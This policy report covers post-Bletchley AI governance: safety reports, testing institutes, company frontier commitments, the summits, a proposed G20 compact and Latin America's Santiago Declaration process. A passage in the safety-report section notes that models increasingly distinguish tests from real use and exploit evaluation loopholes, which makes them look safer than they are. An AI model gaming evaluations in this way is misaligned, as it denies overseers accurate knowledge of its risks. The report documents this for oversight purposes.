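The Bletchley governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI, develop the public sector's ability to test it, and keep talking. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they handle dangerous capabilities. By December 2026, all four efforts had produced some results. Scientists had published two full reports, several governments were testing new models, and 20 companies had promised to publish the limits of the risk they would accept. Governments also kept meeting, but their summits moved away from catastrophic risks towards investment, access and development. Britain hopes to put catastrophic risks back on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

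### The International AI Safety Report

The report that Britain commissioned from Yoshua Bengio at Bletchley has become a series. The main editions have come out shortly before each summit, and its writers added two short updates in 2025 because a yearly report goes out of date quickly.

| Date | Edition | Next summit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris |
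| October 2025 | Update on capabilities and what they mean for risk | |
| November 2025 | Update on technical safeguards and risk management | |
| February 2026 | Second full report | New Delhi |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the latest edition, drew on more than 100 experts, over 30 of whom wrote it. Its senior advisers disagree on many points. They include Stuart Russell, who has warned for years that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such predictions.

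Each participating government nominates one person to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but cannot overrule the writers. The British government's AI Security Institute supplies the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio's research institute in Montreal helps. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, member governments approve the main summaries line by line. Bengio's team doesn't need this approval, so it can work faster and publish findings that a government dislikes. But no government has endorsed the conclusions, so any government can ignore those it finds awkward.

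The 2026 panel has members from 29 countries, including China and India, as well as the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States backed the first full report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. The government with the most influence over frontier developers therefore no longer backs the one project meant to give governments a common set of facts. American companies still reviewed the report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

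### What the latest edition concludes

Bengio and his team narrowed the subject in 2026 to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which they had covered a year earlier. On the dangers that most worried governments at Bletchley, they found:

- **Cyber attacks.** Criminals and groups linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.
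- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make such weapons. Experts still find it hard to judge how far practical obstacles hold people back.
- **Loss of control.** Existing systems were not capable of escaping human control, but they were getting better at relevant skills, such as working on their own.

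The first two findings are better supported than anything governments had in 2023, when participants at a Bletchley roundtable thought the best models made attacks only slightly easier. The third rests on evidence published before December 2025, which is old for this field.

The conclusions about safeguards are mixed. Developers have made it harder to get harmful answers out of their models, but some users still get them. Several layers of protection work better than one. Misuse of models that anyone can download is harder to prevent and trace.

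At Bletchley, governments planned to rely on testing models before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that they find loopholes in evaluations, so a model could look safer in a government laboratory than it is outside. Even without this problem, pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

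Bengio's team say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. The team do not say which mistake is worse, because their mandate excludes policy recommendations.

### The AI safety institutes

The United States announced its AI safety institute around the same time as Britain did. Vice-President Kamala Harris said it would draw up standards for testing models, Quartz reported. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed with their own institutes. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed that their institutes should work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the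 EU. China was not a member, but set up its own association of research bodies as a counterpart in early 2025.

The word "safety" has since disappeared from several of the names.

| Original name | Current name | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Britain) | AI Security Institute, since February 2025 | More work on crime and national security, none on bias or freedom of speech |
| AI Safety Institute (United States) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since June 2025 | A contact point for companies that volunteer for tests, which also assesses foreign models |
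| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, since December 2025 | More emphasis on methods of measurement |

The British change brought the institute closer to the Bletchley agenda, which had focused mainly on weapons and cyber attacks, and further from the unions and campaigners who had wanted more attention to discrimination. The American change was more of a break with that agenda. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that for too long people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

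The American government became more willing to intervene in 2026, even though the administration disliked the language of safety. In June it had Anthropic restrict its newest models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess what the model could do. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The Bletchley testing plan had left open whether a government could make a company delay a release, and the United States was the first to show that one could.

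### What the tests have found

The British and American institutes tested some models jointly before release. In December 2024 they published results for OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. This was a useful measure of progress, but neither government could tell from it whether o1 was safe to release, because nobody had decided what score would be too high.

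More recently, Britain's AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months.

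Suppose an American company finds that its new model is dangerously good at breaking into computer systems, and gives access only to vetted security firms. On these figures, a downloadable model with similar abilities might appear within about half a year. The restriction would still be worthwhile, because the firms could repair vulnerable systems in the meantime. But no country can keep such abilities from spreading for long by supervising only its own companies.

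### Access without legal powers

The British institute can test unreleased models only if companies agree. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain would have to pass a law to give the institute the power to make companies share models. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with building testing software that other national institutes use. They count similar bodies in ten other countries.

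In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partner countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration reversed the decision 17 days later, again allowing companies to share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

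The American reason made some sense. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a government will want to repair its own computers before more people gain access to the model. But the episode showed that the British institute depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as foreign companies. A British law would help only with the companies, which might still hesitate to defy the American government.

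Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access by helping British testing firms grow and researching ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents have done. These are sensible additions, but they would not replace early access, because an outside firm that examines a model after its release cannot stop a dangerous one from going on sale.

Britain is strengthening ties with individual allies. On 13 October it renewed a partnership with Canada, whose AI institute still has "safety" in its name. The two countries will share information on frontier risks, work on common standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Sensitive reports will go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence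 alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This makes it easier to exchange secrets but leaves out members of the testing network such as Kenya and Japan.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley. Four more joined later. The commitments were more definite than the Bletchley Declaration's call for openness.

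| Where they are based | Signatories |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere |
| France | Mistral AI |

The Chinese signatories are the most notable, since no Chinese company had joined the testing plan at Bletchley. They include Zhipu, which makes the GLM models that the British institute later tested, but not DeepSeek.

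Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. A framework of this kind has four main parts:

1. The company assesses a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitors how close its models are to them.
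3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting the weights of an unreleased model.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing can bring the risk back down, the company will not develop or release the model at all.

The Hiroshima code allows a developer to release a model even after finding that it helps a beginner with a dangerous virus. But if a company has set its threshold under the Seoul commitments at that level of help, it has to add protections, check that they work, and hold the model back if they don't.

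The company, however, sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, but does not need anyone's approval. It may leave details out of the public version if publishing them would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but it should then share more with trusted actors. As with the Hiroshima code, two companies could comply while doing very different things.

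On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed in a statement in Seoul to work on identifying thresholds for severe risk and to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Their examples of what might count included a model that meaningfully helps a group make chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight. China took part in the meeting but did not join the statement. The governments announced no common thresholds in Paris, which left only those that companies had set for themselves.

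### How the summits changed

Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit". The organisers of the next three dropped "safety" from the name.

| Summit | Who joined the main text | What governments emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Serious, even catastrophic, risks from frontier AI |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Safety, innovation and inclusion as related goals |
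| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | Access, open AI, jobs and the environment |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Skills, access, science and economic growth |

The change in priorities began in Seoul, where leaders gave innovation and inclusion the same standing as safety. But they kept frontier risk on the agenda, and the ministers' work on risk thresholds went further than the Bletchley Declaration.

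Governments departed further from the Bletchley agenda at the Paris summit. In their statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, they listed six priorities, beginning with wider access to AI to reduce digital divides. They wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, among several other qualities. In a short passage on safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they added none and did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of private investment in AI in France.

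The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain's complaint was closer to the original purpose of the summits, but refusing alongside the United States made the two positions look alike.

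The host organised the New Delhi programme around seven themes, only one of which was safe and trusted AI. The others included skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and the sharing of AI resources such as computing power. In the declaration, governments treated security and trust mainly as a foundation for economic and social benefits, and favoured voluntary measures led by industry. Companies made new commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages. These measures would be useful, but they don't address when a company should withhold a model.

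Common Dreams reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible, told reporters on the eve of the declaration that there was "huge consensus" and that India was seeking as many signatories as possible, hopefully more than 80. The declaration drew 88, including the United States, which had not signed the Paris declaration. The text required little of its signatories, which made it easier to sign.

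Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### Was the change justified?

Bletchley's agenda was arguably too narrow for most of the world. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A minister in a country with low use has reason to ask first how schools and hospitals can get the technology. In his foreword to the 2026 report, Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to how well institutions are prepared. He also called for fair access to computing power and data.

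The later summits also addressed some of the complaints about Bletchley. Unions had objected that the declaration ignored workers, and the Paris summit made jobs a priority. Many more governments took part. The institutes and Bengio's team kept working on frontier risks after leaders turned to other subjects.

The argument against the change is that development and investment already had plenty of forums, while frontier risk had very few. That is even clearer now, and another summit on AI's benefits adds little to the meetings that already exist. A Brookings commentary lists the AI meetings held or prepared over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, including the G7 summit, the first UN dialogue on AI governance, two conferences of the UN's telecommunications agency and a large Chinese conference in Shanghai.

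The timing was also poor, because leaders moved away from frontier risks just as evidence for some of them was growing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity for this reason. His company would gain from being seen as responsible, but it would also have had to comply with any stricter rules, so his criticism deserves some weight.

On balance, governments were right to widen the agenda but had no good reason to abandon the work on thresholds. They could have discussed access to AI and dangerous capabilities at the same meetings. Scientists at the technical bodies can measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon, but how much help is too much is a political decision that governments have to make.

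### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI. He warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

His warning drew on a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also describes their evidence that companies already use AI to build AI. OpenAI, for instance, valued its research agents' work in September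 at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

This assessment is much more worrying than Rishi Sunak's in 2023, when he told people not to lose sleep over losing control of AI. It is also more urgent than the International AI Safety Report of ten months earlier.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

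- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

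The third would go furthest beyond Bletchley, where governments planned to evaluate models but did not say that outsiders should be able to check how a company manages risk. The first is the hardest to achieve. If the institute is right that no known method makes models reliably follow their developers' intentions, no developer can fully meet it today. Governments could treat it as a distant goal, or as a reason to delay systems that fail to meet it. Burnham has not said which he means, and his outline sets no threshold and gives no one the power to stop a release.

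The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. These may show how strict the compact is likely to be. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to work with it.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has chosen to seek this agreement before introducing a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Waiting could allow British rules to match those of other countries. But the institute still has no legal right to examine a model, and Britain could grant it that right without waiting for the G20. Doing so would also make Burnham's call for independent checks more convincing.

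The G20 has an advantage over Bletchley as a forum because its members include most of the world's largest economies and its leaders already meet regularly. Its disadvantage is that it needs consensus among members that include Russia, which was not at Bletchley. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs the support of the United States and China.

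According to The Straits Times, President Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, but his AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This requirement resembles part of Burnham's second guardrail. Other governments have also taken up the subject, including Canada's, whose prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the UN General Assembly on 21 September.

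### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks on AI between the United States and China have broadened under Donald Trump. Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

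Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, that agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

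China's wording is very close to Burnham's main principle, so he may be able to persuade both powers to accept the principle in a G20 text. Getting them to agree on checks will be much harder, since each would worry about revealing secrets to the other.

The incident channel could matter sooner. If an AI agent built in one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, officials there would need to know quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. A direct line would give them someone to ask, though it would help only if both governments answered honestly.

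## What did the Santiago Declaration decide, and what has followed?

In the Santiago Declaration, 20 governments from Latin America and the Caribbean agreed that AI should respect human rights, suit the region's cultures and not deepen its inequalities. They also wanted more say in global rules. They took the modest step of setting up a working group, led by Chile, to prepare for an intergovernmental council on AI. Three years later, the working group is permanent, but the council does not appear to exist. The governments have held two more summits and approved two 12-month work plans, which consist mostly of studies, guides and training.

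### The researchers' declaration

Some of the ideas came from scientists. Khipu, which organises a Latin American conference on AI, held its second meeting at the University of the Republic in Montevideo from 6 to 10 March 2023 (Khipu, 2025). More than 100 specialists signed the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its impact on Latin America there, according to Inria Chile, a branch of the French computing research institute.

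In the declaration's opening lines, quoted in El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia* (2023), the researchers acknowledge both AI's productive potential and the risks of letting it grow without reflection. They urged governments and companies to put AI at the service of people and to consider the region's own problems. According to Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, the researchers wanted anyone introducing these systems to assess the risks, with procedures for detecting whether a system reinforces stereotypes or deepens inequality. They also raised the effects on jobs.

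Seven months later, the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades' *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) borrowed from this text, naming it in two footnotes as the basis for passages on cheap data work and on stereotypes. A sentence in an intergovernmental declaration can rarely be traced so directly to a scientific conference. The researchers' text has almost the same name as the declaration that ministers adopted in the same city in October 2024, so the two are easy to confuse.

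### The summit and its signatories

Chile's science ministry organised the Santiago meeting with UNESCO and CAF, and the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, led the negotiations. She argued that the region had a chance to cooperate on AI from an early stage, which it had not done with the internet. The United Nations was due to present a proposal on AI governance by December, and she thought it would be historic if Latin America joined that discussion as a bloc, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023).

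Mediabanco (2023) reported that 18 countries were present when the forum opened on 23 October. By the end, 20 had signed the declaration. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) places the signing meeting at La Moneda, the presidential palace.

| Part of the region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| South America | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay, Venezuela |
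| Central America and Mexico | Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico |
| Caribbean islands | Cuba, Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |

The signatories include the region's largest economies, as well as governments that agree on very little else. Bolivia, Panama and most of the English-speaking Caribbean did not sign.

### What worried the governments

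The declaration consists of 14 opening paragraphs, 11 proclamations and a short list of decisions. The opening paragraphs are the most distinctive part, because the governments use them to explain what they think is wrong.

The Santiago Declaration begins with human rights and affirms that people have the same rights online as offline. It calls UNESCO's Recommendation an important reference for building international agreement, and draws most of its principles from that document. It warns that, without proper safeguards, AI can reinforce discrimination and gender bias and widen gaps within and between countries.

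In the second paragraph, the governments say they want people in the region to take part in research and development, not merely to supply raw data or manual annotations with little added value. Annotation means labelling material by hand so that a model can learn from it. For example, a worker in Caracas might mark pedestrians in thousands of street photographs for a foreign maker of driverless cars, earning a small fee for each picture while the expertise and the profits stay abroad. The governments also call it urgent to build the region's cultures into the technology, with products that people there design for their own needs.

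In the last opening paragraph, the governments say that developing countries have been absent from, or poorly represented in, the global coordination and governance of technology. The governments want stronger regional and international cooperation, with special attention to the least developed countries.

In the declaration's paragraph on companies, the governments say that everyone who designs, develops or uses AI has a duty to respect human rights. They describe due diligence (checking for possible harm and dealing with it) as an ethical minimum, but add that it should follow each country's own legislation. This weakens the paragraph, because a company could face strict due diligence rules in one country and none in another.

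### The 11 proclamations

In the second part, the governments set out what should happen:

1. States should develop AI policies and institutions, taking into account UNESCO's Recommendation and its two assessment tools.
2. The signatories will begin to analyse whether they need new laws on AI.
3. Most people should understand how AI will affect their lives, and teachers need emotional as well as technical skills.
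4. Countries should promote inclusive AI and gender equity.
5. Monitoring AI's effects on workers is a priority.
6. The region needs more investment in AI to help solve its problems.
7. It also needs better evidence about AI's effects on society, with data broken down by group.
8. Countries can benefit from coordinated positions, with a view to making their own decisions about AI.
9. Innovation needs the right conditions, including for solutions developed within the region.
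10. The data used to train systems should be better governed and more representative.
11. Sharing computing power and other infrastructure would be a good idea.

The governments came closest to promising regulation in the second proclamation, but they promised only to start considering it, so a country that did so and decided against any new law would still have kept the promise. The analysis should cover a long list of human rights principles and how to balance limiting risks in advance with encouraging innovation. The governments set no deadline, assigned the work to nobody and did not agree to publish the results.

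The governments spoke of the need to "think about" protecting workers where this proves justified, mainly to avoid worsening unemployment and exclusion among young and vulnerable people. The declaration treated worker protection as a separate subject, which did not happen at Bletchley a week later, but it gave workers no new rights. The wording on shared computing is even weaker. The governments call promoting it "convenient", although few countries in the region could afford a large AI computing centre alone.

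### What they decided

The last part contains six decisions, and two of them thank the organisers. In the other four, the governments agreed to:

- deepen their dialogue on AI
- set up a working group with a view to creating an intergovernmental AI council for the region
- put Chile in charge of the group, ask it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024, and each name a contact person
- consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years

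An outsider could check whether the group met and whether each country had a contact. Progress on the council would be harder to check because the governments did not describe its powers, its budget or when it should start. They could drop the idea without breaking a promise. The fourth decision is also surprisingly cautious, given that UNESCO and CAF had just helped pay for the summit and both had said they were keen to continue.

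### Cartagena, August 2024

Ministers and senior officials from 17 countries met in Cartagena, Colombia, on 8 and 9 August 2024. Fourteen had signed the Santiago Declaration, and Curaçao, Guyana and Panama were new. Mexico, Venezuela and four smaller signatories were missing. OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance* (2026) notes that the meeting was not formally one of the UNESCO summits, although it belongs to the same regional process.

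The timing had to do with the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology that world leaders were due to adopt in September. The ministers wanted any international framework for AI to reflect the region's circumstances, especially its shortages of skilled people, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. Six weeks was probably too short to change much in a text that diplomats had been negotiating for months.

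Most of the other promises in the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la Gobernanza* (2024), published by MinTIC, the Colombian technology ministry, are to exchange knowledge, experience of AI in public services, and good practice in training. The most ambitious subject in the text is general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese that use data suited to the region's cultures. The governments promised only to share good practice on how to build such models, and it would be hard to show that any of them had failed to do so.

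Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph thanking international organisations because some of those named do not represent every country in the region. It probably meant the Organization of American States, in which it does not participate.

### Montevideo and the first roadmap

The second official summit took place in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. Twenty countries took part, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024), and they unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host.

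In the Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit's *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the governments made the working group a permanent forum, agreed to hold a summit every year and passed the group's leadership from Chile to Uruguay. UNESCO and CAF offered to act as its technical secretariat. The ministers also stressed each country's power to set policy according to its own interests, which limits the authority a regional body could have.

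They approved a roadmap for 2024–2025 as well. It promised 11 "products" in five areas, nearly all within 12 months.

| Area | Products |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A survey of AI rules in the region; a method for designing and supervising new ones; a way to coordinate on disinformation |
| Skills and work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders |
| Vulnerable groups | Exchanges and a guide on gender; a study of racism and discrimination in public security |
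| Environment | A guide to using AI for conservation and disaster risk; a study of the damage AI itself may do |
| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on governing training data |

Nine of the 11 are wholly or mainly documents, though some could still be valuable. A small country without specialist lawyers could use the method for designing regulation, which UNESCO and CAF offered to help governments apply. The study of public security covers a field where a biased system can lead to a wrongful arrest.

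The 11 products in the Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit's *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) are much smaller than the problems it describes. The roadmap calls high-performance computing vitally important for the region, but offers a study of how much computing countries want. It also cites a 2020 OECD estimate that automation threatens more than 25% of the region's jobs, compared with an OECD average of 14%. Ministers in Santiago had called monitoring what was happening to workers a priority, but neither of the two products on skills and work would do this. None of the 11 products deals with the people who label data.

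The working group was to review progress twice a year. At their next meeting, ministers concluded that the roadmap had enabled progress on regional instruments for AI governance, according to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The governments' assessment of their own work is too general to show how many of the 11 products they completed.

### Santo Domingo and the second roadmap

The annual summit soon missed a year. In mid-September 2025, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the dates as 2 and 3 October, but the meeting took place on 25 and 26 June 2026, nearly nine months late.

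More than 20 countries sent delegations. They adopted the Santo Domingo Declaration and a roadmap for 2026–2027 with the same five areas and another 12-month horizon. The Dominican Republic took over the working group for that period, as reported in DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The governments described the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. The main outputs on the OECD's list are:

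- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation
- an open online course on taking account of gender in AI policy
- a regional standard for data infrastructure
- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and on sandboxes for trying out uses of data

The specialist group is the most concrete of these. It will bring together technical experts, academics and international organisations to monitor disinformation and develop tools for a joint response, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), an article by the science news service SciDev.Net. If a fabricated recording of a candidate spread two days before an election, officials could ask the group whether colleagues elsewhere had seen the same method, and follow the playbook's agreed procedure.

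The governments had promised in 2024 to convene a subgroup of national institutions on this subject. That subgroup either led to the new one or made little progress. Luciana Benotti, a language model specialist at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, also told SciDev.Net that no mathematical method can separate true from false output by generative AI. So a specialist group can help countries react to a forgery, but it cannot give them a reliable detector.

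Federico Lecumberry, who teaches machine learning at the University of the Republic and sits on Khipu's steering committee, welcomed the work on disinformation but noticed that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the agreement. To him, sovereignty means using knowledge that people in the region produce for the region, which is close to what the researchers had asked for in March 2023. In Montevideo, the ministers had called the roadmap a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty.

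Progress on shared computing has been slow. Governments thought it worth promoting in 2023, ordered a study of demand in 2024 and planned further studies and workshops in 2026. The studies may be necessary before anyone spends a large sum, but no government has yet promised the money.

### What happened to the council?

The permanent working group has in practice taken the council's place. Neither the ministers' Montevideo declaration nor the OECD's account of the Santo Domingo text mentions a council. The OECD describes the working group as the permanent body that coordinates the process, monitors the roadmap and updates its outputs.

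The working group was probably the easier choice. A council of governments would have needed rules on membership and voting, and perhaps a budget that national parliaments had to approve. The working group needs only a willing chair and a contact in each country, and it can survive a change of government in any one of them.

The drawback is that it relies heavily on UNESCO and CAF, which supply the secretariat, the technical help and much of the money. The first roadmap is partly a work plan for them, since one of its stated purposes is to guide the support they give. CAF had already written a practical guide to designing AI policies, which the ministers recommended. CAF's president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, promised in 2023 to help the region act as a bloc. UNESCO and CAF also work together outside the summits. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education* reports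 that CAF is a partner in the observatory, which supports teacher training and education policy.

Without this support, the second summit might well not have happened. But if either organisation changed its priorities, the governments would have to provide their own money and staff, which they have so far avoided.

The region also has several bodies doing similar work. When the Santiago group began, eLAC, the region's digital agenda, already had a separate working group on AI. Its coordinators were Chile's national AI centre, the Chilean ministry that also led the Santiago group, and the Uruguayan agency that later organised the Montevideo summit, according to CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). CEPAL (ECLAC in English) provided that group's secretariat. The overlap made coordination easier, but a few officials had to serve two processes with much the same aims.

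On 3 November 2026, the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain and Portugal, launched an AI alliance in Madrid. Its aims include responsible AI and stronger digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from both the alliance and the accompanying declaration, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Both countries had signed in Santiago and in Cartagena. Etcheverry hoped the region would speak as a bloc, which looks harder to achieve now than it did in 2023.

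### Have national policies changed?

Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net that the number of documents matters less than how many countries turn their commitments into public policy. This test is sensible but hard to apply, because many governments were already working on AI policy when they signed.

UNESCO readiness assessments offer the best evidence of what has followed, because the signatories said in Santiago that they would take UNESCO's tools into account. Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026) lists eight countries and territories in the region that published theirs between April 2025 and when the Center for AI and Digital Policy completed a 2026 index: Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay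 had already completed one.

Twelve of these 14 signed the Santiago Declaration, so more than half of the signatories have carried out an assessment. The summits may have encouraged them, particularly after ministers in Montevideo expressed interest in having every country assessed. But Antigua and Barbuda and Curaçao carried out assessments without signing in Santiago, and UNESCO was promoting the method worldwide, so some of the 12 would surely have gone ahead anyway.

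The link to legislation is weaker, as three countries show.

**Chile** updated its national AI policy in May 2024, as its early UNESCO assessment had recommended, and the government sent Congress a bill to regulate AI systems according to their risk. The assessment plausibly contributed to both. The declaration is harder to credit, because Etcheverry was responsible for the Santiago negotiations and the bill, so Chile may have written its own plans into the regional text.

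**Brazil** had a bill before its Senate in May 2023, five months before the summit, so the declaration cannot have prompted it. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Brazilian politicians also had a more detailed model in the European Union's AI law.

**Peru** passed a general law on AI in July 2023, also before the Santiago Declaration, and issued detailed rules under it in September 2025. It has since approved a national AI strategy for 2026–2030, which appears in the OECD's policy database alongside the *Declaración de Santiago para promover una inteligencia artificial ética*. Peru's readiness report and its strategy came out fairly close together, so officials could have used one to write the other. That would show the influence of UNESCO's method, which Peru could have used without signing the declaration.

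No law in any of the three can be traced to the declaration. The most direct connection between a summit and a national policy is in the Dominican Republic. *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (Fernández, 2026) reports that on the first day of the Santo Domingo meeting, the government announced it would approve a code of ethics by decree within days, covering how public bodies develop, buy and use AI. Hosting the summit gave the government a reason to have something to announce and a date to work towards, though officials had presumably been drafting the code for some time.

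The roadmaps could provide better evidence. If a ministry said it had written a bill using the regional method for designing regulation, the connection would be much clearer than it is from comparing dates.

### What civil society wants

Globethics, an international ethics organisation, coordinated a joint position paper by civil society groups and universities, which they presented at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Thirty organisations contributed through a survey, an online seminar and a meeting in Santo Domingo the day before the summit. Eighteen organisations endorsed the final text, including Chile's national AI centre and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. None of them is a trade union, and the paper represents an active part of civil society more than the whole.

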